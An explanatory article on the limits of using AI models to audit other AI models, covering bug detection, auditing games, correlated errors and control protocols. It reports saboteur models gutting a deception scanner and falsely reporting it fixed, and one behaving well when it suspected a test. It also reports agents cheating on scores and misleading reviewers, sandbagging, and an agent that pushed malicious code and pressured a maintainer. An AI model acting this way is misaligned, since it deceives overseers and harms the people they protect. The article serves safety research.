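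The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, more than 166 probably remain. Echo calls the 121 issues potential, and if some aren't real, the true number is probably lower, because a false alarm is likely to come from only one model and so makes the overlap look too small. Still, if a single model has roughly a 1 in 6 chance of finding a given flaw, its failure to find any is weak evidence that there are none, however good its reports are.

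Different kinds of tools also miss different bugs. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two systems that Google regularly runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, presumably because developers fix a bug that one tool finds before the other can find it. In separate experiments, the overlap was closer to 60%. On either figure, a substantial number of bugs would have remained for one tool to find after the other found nothing more. Luu says fuzzing usually finds more bugs than simply asking a model to look for them, with fewer false alarms.

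An auditor can also miss a problem because it never examined the relevant material. Anthropic explains that its first search for break-ins by Claude missed the January 2026 incident because it relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. When an auditor reports no problems, others can check whether it left anything out, at least if it has to list everything it examined. It is much harder to establish whether it paid proper attention to what it listed.

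Some researchers want language models to judge whether a program is free of bugs, as well as look for them. Li and Song built NLForge for this. It starts with the functions that don't depend on others, then moves on to the functions that depend on those. For each function, a language model describes in ordinary language what the function does to memory and what it needs from the code that calls it. The model then uses these descriptions to check the functions that depend on it. This worked better on several groups of test programs than showing the model everything at once, but in some cases it introduced new kinds of failure.

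Such a verifier could pass unsafe code. If the description of one function omits the fact that it releases a block of memory, every function that uses the block afterwards will look safe. A formal verifier would have rejected a false description, but here the only check is another call to a language model. AI judges also passed some of the faulty specifications for Verus. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which renaming the variables in a piece of code changed models' verdicts on it, although the program still did the same thing.

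A dishonest auditor is more dangerous when it reports no bugs than when it reports some. If it invents a bug, it will be caught when its demonstration fails, but it can hide a real bug just by not reporting it. It might have a reason to hide one if it shares the faults or aims of the model it is auditing.

### What if the bug doesn't crash anything?

Demonstrations of bugs are most convincing when there is a general oracle, meaning a sign of failure that applies across programs, such as a crash. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, usually don't have one. Claude found an example in Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips. The module checked firmware before loading it, but an attacker could swap the firmware between the two steps. The swap doesn't cause a crash, and the check's result is correct for the original firmware.

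In December 2026 Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The researchers took 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the compression programs zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png. They ran each method three times on each bug. In some trials, they told Claude Mythos 5 which rule the program broke. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, gives the results of those trials:

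| Method | What the model does | Bugs found, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | Tries to argue that the program always obeys the rule, and looks for a bug where the argument fails | 21 |
| Code review | Reads the source code and looks for faults | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | Has a tool run the program on symbols instead of values, and solve for inputs that break the rule | 13 |
| Fuzzing | Writes checks for the rule, which a fuzzer then tests on masses of generated inputs | 1 |

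Without being told the rule, the model found 11 of the 21 bugs by code review and 8 by informal proof. With so few bugs, that difference could easily be luck. Knowing the rule had a much larger effect, which suggests that working out what a program should do is a big part of the difficulty. But the rule was also a generous hint, because the program was known to break it.

Fuzzing did surprisingly poorly, given that the model had the rule and could write an oracle for it. An oracle only helps if some input triggers the fault, and random inputs seldom meet several unusual conditions at once. For example, no FFmpeg test had included a video frame of 65,536 slices. The choice of bugs may also have put fuzzing at a disadvantage, if earlier fuzzing had already removed the ones it could find. Symbolic execution can aim for rare conditions, but the number of paths through a program can double with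 each yes-or-no decision, so thirty in a row can give about a billion paths. A model that reads the code can ignore most of them as irrelevant, which is probably why the two simplest methods did best.

An informal proof is useful mainly when it fails. If a step doesn't work, the model can look for a bug there and try to demonstrate it. If every step seems to work, the result is a clean verdict based on reasons that no proof checker has confirmed. The same is partly true when the model writes formal mathematics but nobody checks that it describes the program correctly. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's programming toolkits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't show whether the rest of the code is correct.

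Many of the new bugs were in programs whose own job is to check that something is safe or correct. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, and a component called the eBPF verifier has to reject any that could do harm. Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 cases where the verifier's reasoning was unsound. In one case, dating from 2020, the verifier correctly assumed that a certain pointer, a 64-bit number giving a location in memory, is never zero. But it applied this to a comparison that looks only at the last 32 bits, which can all be zero even if the whole number isn't, just as 5,000 ends in three zeros. The verifier therefore let through a dangerous memory access that could give an ordinary user more power over the machine.

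Claude also found several dozen faults in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors in ordinary code. One fault makes the compiler accept a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that this fault dates from April 2019 and was still open on 3 December 2026.

These findings are easier to check than most logic bugs because Rust and the eBPF verifier have explicit guarantees. Anyone can check that the compiler accepts the five-line program, then use another tool to confirm that it reads freed memory. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, still had people who knew Rust well review the example before he filed it, and he held back a batch of other candidates until someone could check them. If a program has no written rules, a demonstration can show what it does, but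 its developers have to decide whether that behavior is wrong.

The models are quickly getting better at finding these bugs. Without being told the rule, Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement may come from memory, because newer models have seen some of the old bugs and their fixes. But memory can't explain all of the results, because the models also found 316 bugs outside the test set in the old versions of the programs, and 127 of those were neither fixed nor previously known. Even Mythos 5.2 missed six of the 21 bugs, which puts its detection rate close to the 70% in the example of 1,000 files.

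### What if there is nothing to run?

People who check AI systems also have to make judgements that no demonstration can settle, such as which of two safety research proposals is more promising. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of such proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single model's score, but a more likely one for the best score among several models. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November on newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The human figure is also well below 100%, so a model could be right on some pairs where it disagrees with the experts, and nobody can tell which pairs those are.

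Other studies report better results for AI judges. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. The model and the experts agreed least about soundness, the quality that matters most in an audit. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between two experts on 50 proposals, and of 0.51 to 0.59 between the three best AI judges and the experts' average.

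The second comparison flatters the models a little. An average of two people's scores contains less noise than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. If two experts correlate at r = 0.56, a third who was equally good should correlate with their average at:

r ÷ √((1 + r) ÷ 2) = 0.63

The AI judges were all below that. Studies like these may also be easier than TASTE, because correlations tend to be higher when ideas vary widely in quality, and a judge can do well by recognising the obviously poor ones.

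Better models don't necessarily have better taste in research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI agents' research proposals with what human researchers later published, and found that newer models' proposals were no closer to the published work. Reviewers expected the AI proposals that matched no human paper to be the least likely to succeed. But reviewers also make mistakes. A real 2026 paper about detecting sabotage in AI agents' work was rated below two AI-written proposals and was itself guessed to be AI-written.

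Giving an AI judge a detailed scoring guide may help, though the evidence is weak. In a study for *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), people looked at pairs of research attempts on which two AI judges disagreed. They agreed with the judge that had a scoring guide 63% of the time, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard they expect of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's benchmark index are roughly equal. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to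 reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the important findings.

The gap between the benchmark scores and the hand grading suggests that benchmarks can mislead people choosing an auditor. Benchmarks mostly use tasks with answers that a program can check, so a model's skill at finding bugs may be a poor guide to its skill at judging a safety case. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a judge when people can't independently check its preference.

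Some judgements can be turned into claims that people can check. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did this when they cited the CrowdStrike update as a counterexample to its theory of severe harm. An AI auditor could have supplied the same example, and a reader could have confirmed the facts without trusting the auditor. A company can ask an AI auditor to support each objection with a specific counterexample, a calculation or a document people can look up. It can't ask for the same kind of support when the auditor reports that the argument is sound.

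## Can AI systems be trusted to audit other AI systems?

To trust a clean verdict from an AI auditor, a company needs to know how often the auditor finds faults that are there, whether it misses the same faults as other reviewers, and whether it reports everything it finds. Researchers have measured the first two reasonably well, but there is much less evidence about the third.

### Can an AI auditor find a hidden trait?

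The usual experiment is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have an unwanted trait and not to reveal it, and another team tries to identify the trait. As with planted bugs, the first team knows the answer, so the game gives a rough probability of detection.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an early auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Four human teams investigated a model that secretly tried to exploit the errors of reward models, which stand in for human raters. Three teams discovered this objective. The fourth, which could only chat with the model and could not see its weights or training data, did not.

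People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI investigator solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early idea and neglect others. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of including at least one success, so the pooled attempts may often have failed in the same way, or the pooling may have discarded some correct answers. The 42% may also overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic had used this game to develop it.

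Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to separate the transcripts that showed them from many that only looked worrying.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of games, with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it only chatted with the models, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had the target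 model continue many varied fragments of text.

The success rate depended heavily on the behaviour and on how the researchers had planted it. The auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by chatting alone. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been penalised for confessing it. The auditor's success rate on those models averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool raised it more than 2.1 percentage points above the rate for chatting alone. A company can't know which of these models its own most resembles, so it can't assume that its auditor's detection probability is 58%.

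Some tools made the auditor worse. One changed the target model's internal activity to make the model more honest, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false reports.

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often the auditor would flag a model with nothing to find. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this with human auditors in a game about sandbagging, or hiding one's abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three always performed as well as they could but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

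After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Training on a single example of a correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that kind of test. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it had occurred. The game was deliberately hard, since one team had trained the models to fool the other, and five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

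Auditors do much better when a model does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that they had not trained to sabotage. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. With its help, a human researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours.

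On its own, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It detected the sabotage by the other two when summarising individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall reports. This failure is encouraging because a company can reduce it by having people read the transcripts the auditor scored as most suspicious. The researchers add that the auditor would have succeeded alone if the two innocent models had behaved as well as public Claude models. They misbehaved more often, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

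### What can AI researchers fix?

AI systems seem more dependable when a test can score their work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten known failures in a small open model. The failures included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and kept improving whichever scored best.

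For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also helped on a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers had also asked 28 experienced people for ideas, which covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

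All of this depended on somebody having already recognised the failure and built a test for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI safety research consists of tasks that are hard to judge, so the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anybody. This is a reasonable worry, because AI judges performed weakly when choosing between safety proposals.

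Some agents cheated even on the measurable tasks. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In 10 it built training data that imitated the test, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan (some attempts did more than one). None of the results the researchers reported came from this cheating. But the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% would leave out any trick that this model tends to overlook.

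### Do different auditors miss the same faults?

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of the 100 faults in a system. If their misses are independent, the second auditor will miss 4 of the 20 faults that the first missed. If their misses overlap more, and the second auditor misses 60% of those 20, 12 faults will remain. The second auditor is still worth having, since it catches 8 faults that the first didn't, but a company that assumed independence would expect 4 remaining faults instead of 12.

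The general formula, given by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, is:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example, 12% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers had once hoped. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. In a million random tests, six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same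 test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some tests eight failed together, which would practically never have happened if each program had failed independently once in 1,000 tests.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They collected 48 working programs from five agent systems, written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same tests.

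Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is big enough.

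Combining programs helped despite the shared mistakes. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131. The vote removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but it couldn't correct the geometry when two of the three programs had it wrong.

Language models share mistakes on ordinary questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes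 become more alike as the models become more capable.

Errors in the answer keys may explain a little of this overlap in mistakes, because when a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Neither explanation gives a company much reason to rely on a second audit, because the faults a first audit misses are likely to be the ones that are easy to overlook.

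A bigger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about this many independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would hardly ever all be wrong together. The human judges did better, equivalent to 5.8 independent ones, but the test favoured them because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave.

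Choosing auditors for their differences may help only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same family, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. The formula shows why. In the table below, the first auditor always misses 20% of faults.

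| Second auditor | Its miss rate | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, equally good | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Different, equally good | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Different, but worse | 30% | 0.3 | 11.5% |
| Similar, but better | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |

An auditor that differs from the others but misses more faults can be hardly any better than a similar one. A company therefore needs to measure both how well an auditor finds faults and how much it overlaps with the others, because it can't infer either from who developed the auditor.

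Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For the coding assistant, the claims could be "this change lets the assistant delete a protected file" and "this change does not let the assistant delete a protected file". One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test can't detect an error when both auditors consistently give the same wrong answer, and it catches less as models get better at avoiding contradictions.

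### Do models favour their own work?

An AI auditor may overrate a model that resembles it. In a study by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher scores than their accuracy justified.

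Hiding who wrote each answer may not do much to stop AI judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing who had written each answer made the bias slightly smaller, if anything. A model probably prefers its own answer for the same reasons it gave that answer, and those reasons still apply when the name is hidden.

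In other settings, a model's judgment can depend on whose work it thinks it is judging. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated identical work as more correct and less harmful when told it was their own. The effect was stronger for poor work, where an auditor most needs to be strict, and letting the models reason first didn't remove it. For essays, the effect was larger when the work appeared as the model's own previous turn in a conversation. A company can avoid this bias by giving the work to a fresh copy of the model as somebody else's, but it needs a different model to deal with the shared preferences.

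### Would an auditor report what it finds?

Treutlein and colleagues give an example of how an AI system could undermine an audit. They asked one of their saboteur models to repair a crashing program that scanned AI output for signs of deception. The model replaced the program's lists of suspicious phrases with empty lists and reported that the service was fixed. The program would then have run without crashing but detected no deception in any output.

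That model had been trained to do damage, so its behaviour doesn't show how likely such behaviour is, only that it is possible. But one of the two models that hadn't been trained for sabotage also gave a clearly false and misleading report when it acted as a monitor. Ordinary training could also produce an unreliable auditor, because a reward-seeking model may learn to write reports that please the developer if the developer's graders reward them.

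Even an honest AI auditor's report can mislead, because the company that runs the auditor decides what it sees and which reports to publish. If an auditor flags a serious fault 80% of the time and the company runs it ten times, the chance that at least one report misses the fault is 89%, assuming the runs are independent. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. A company using AI auditors could shop around in an afternoon without contacting anyone, so it should disclose every run.

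### Does the audited model know it is being tested?

An honest auditor can still be fooled if the model it is testing behaves well only during tests. Another of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs received an order to release an AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, it mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered obeying. It also considered that the order might be a test, and that refusing would then earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It refused after checking the order's security code and finding that the code didn't exist, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have passed it.

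Test awareness can make a model look better even if its behaviour has not improved. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises half of all tests, auditors will measure a rate of 10%. If its successor has the same habits but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 2%, although customers would see no improvement.

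This makes some recent results hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), along with the finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reading the reasoning exposed the saboteur in the previous example, so auditors lose one of their better tools if a model can evade such monitors. Outside testers have also found gaps in how AI companies monitor their own agents.

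In July 2026, during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replaying the scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also included more frequent statements that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

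In the same replays, Mythos 5 did not attack less when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This is evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it thought nothing was real. When the institute asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. An auditor that interviews a model about its values may therefore learn little about what the model will do.

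Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. For some of their measurements, Treutlein and colleagues took records of real coding sessions, stopped at a chosen point and had the model write the next step. Everything the model saw had really happened, so it had fewer clues that it was being tested. But the method can't show what the model would do several steps later, because the rest of the session would depend on its answer.

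### Can a hidden fault pass from one model to the next?

AI companies use existing models to write training data, grade answers and audit new models. A model with a hidden fault might help create a successor with the same fault and then approve that successor. Programmers have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

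Thompson's example was a compiler. People often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need the old version to compile the new one. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the computer's login program, it adds a secret password that opens every account.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.
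3. Compile the altered compiler once, then delete both changes from its source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so a reviewer could read every line without finding anything wrong. But the compiler that people run still contains both changes and adds them to every new version of itself. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

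David A. Wheeler developed a reply, diverse double-compiling, which checks a suspect compiler, A, using an independent compiler, B. The tester first compiles A's source code with B. The resulting compiler contains different machine instructions from A, because B translates differently, but it should behave as A's source code specifies. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with, the output should match A bit for bit, since both come from the same source code and from compilers that behave in the same way. If A contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ.

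Wheeler's method can work even if B contains a trick of its own, as long as that trick doesn't affect how B compiles A. The method assumes that a compiler always produces the same output from the same input. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so an honest mistake in the source code will also be in A.

An independent second system can also be used to check an AI model, but an exact comparison can't. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and two honest auditors can write different reports, so a difference is not evidence of deception. The training data also don't specify exactly how the finished model should behave, as source code does for a compiler.

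Reading the training data may not be enough either. To train their saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues instructed a model to commit sabotage, then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the examples. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, one of the resulting models wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Some examples still contained visible sabotage, unlike the source code in Thompson's attack, but the result suggests that a model can learn an intention that its trainers removed from the text.

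### What do the safeguards assume?

Companies can test an AI auditor as they can a human reviewer, by planting faults and counting how many it misses. This catches careless auditors, but a strong claim about an auditor's reliability requires many planted faults. An auditor that finds all of 30 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of about 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would require it to find all of about 300. The planted faults must be as hard to find as real ones, and the auditor must be unable to tell the two apart. A dishonest auditor that could recognise the planted faults would report all of them and leave out the real ones.

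Using auditors from different developers makes it less likely that an auditor will favour the audited model or share its particular faults. This benefit depends on the developers' models having different weaknesses, which the evidence only partly supports. Companies train their models on much the same public text and may use similar training methods. They may also be unwilling to show a competitor's model the confidential records that a thorough audit needs, although an independent organisation could run several companies' models on its own computers.

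Another approach is to have a weaker model watch a stronger one. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-3.5, which they considered too limited to plot against its developers, check code written by GPT-4. The weaker model can help without understanding all the code, by directing people's limited time to the most suspicious changes. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes to a program and people can inspect 200 of them. Choosing at random gives them a 2% chance of inspecting any particular backdoor. If the weaker model ranks half of all backdoors among the 200 most suspicious changes, that chance rises to 50%. An agent that inserts five backdoors then has only about a 3% chance that all of them escape inspection, if each is flagged independently of the others.

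This assumes that the weaker model is too limited to deceive anyone, and that people recognise a backdoor when they see one. It also assumes that the weaker model can understand the stronger model's tricks, which becomes less plausible as the gap in ability between them grows. For example, a weak checker would have had no reason to find the saboteur's refusal suspicious.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to help a judge who knows less than the models being judged. Two models argue for opposite answers, each tries to expose errors in the other's argument, and a person or a weaker model decides who won. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step small enough to check.

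There is some evidence that AI systems can audit other AI systems. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models read a story and debate the answer to a question about it, then asked judges who couldn't read the story to answer the question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. But the debaters could quote passages from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. A debate about whether a model has hidden goals would involve few facts that a judge could confirm so easily.

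Debate also relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, and on the debaters not sharing a blind spot or cooperating. If neither model finds the flaw in a safety case, the debate won't expose it.

The company with the coding assistant could use debate where its assumptions are easiest to meet. One model would argue that no sequence of commands can get a protected file past the gatekeeper, and a second would be rewarded for finding one. An engineer could check any sequence it found by running it. If it found nothing, that would be stronger evidence that the gatekeeper works than a clean verdict from an auditor with no reward for finding faults. The company would still need to plant a few faults in the gatekeeper to test whether the second model can find them.
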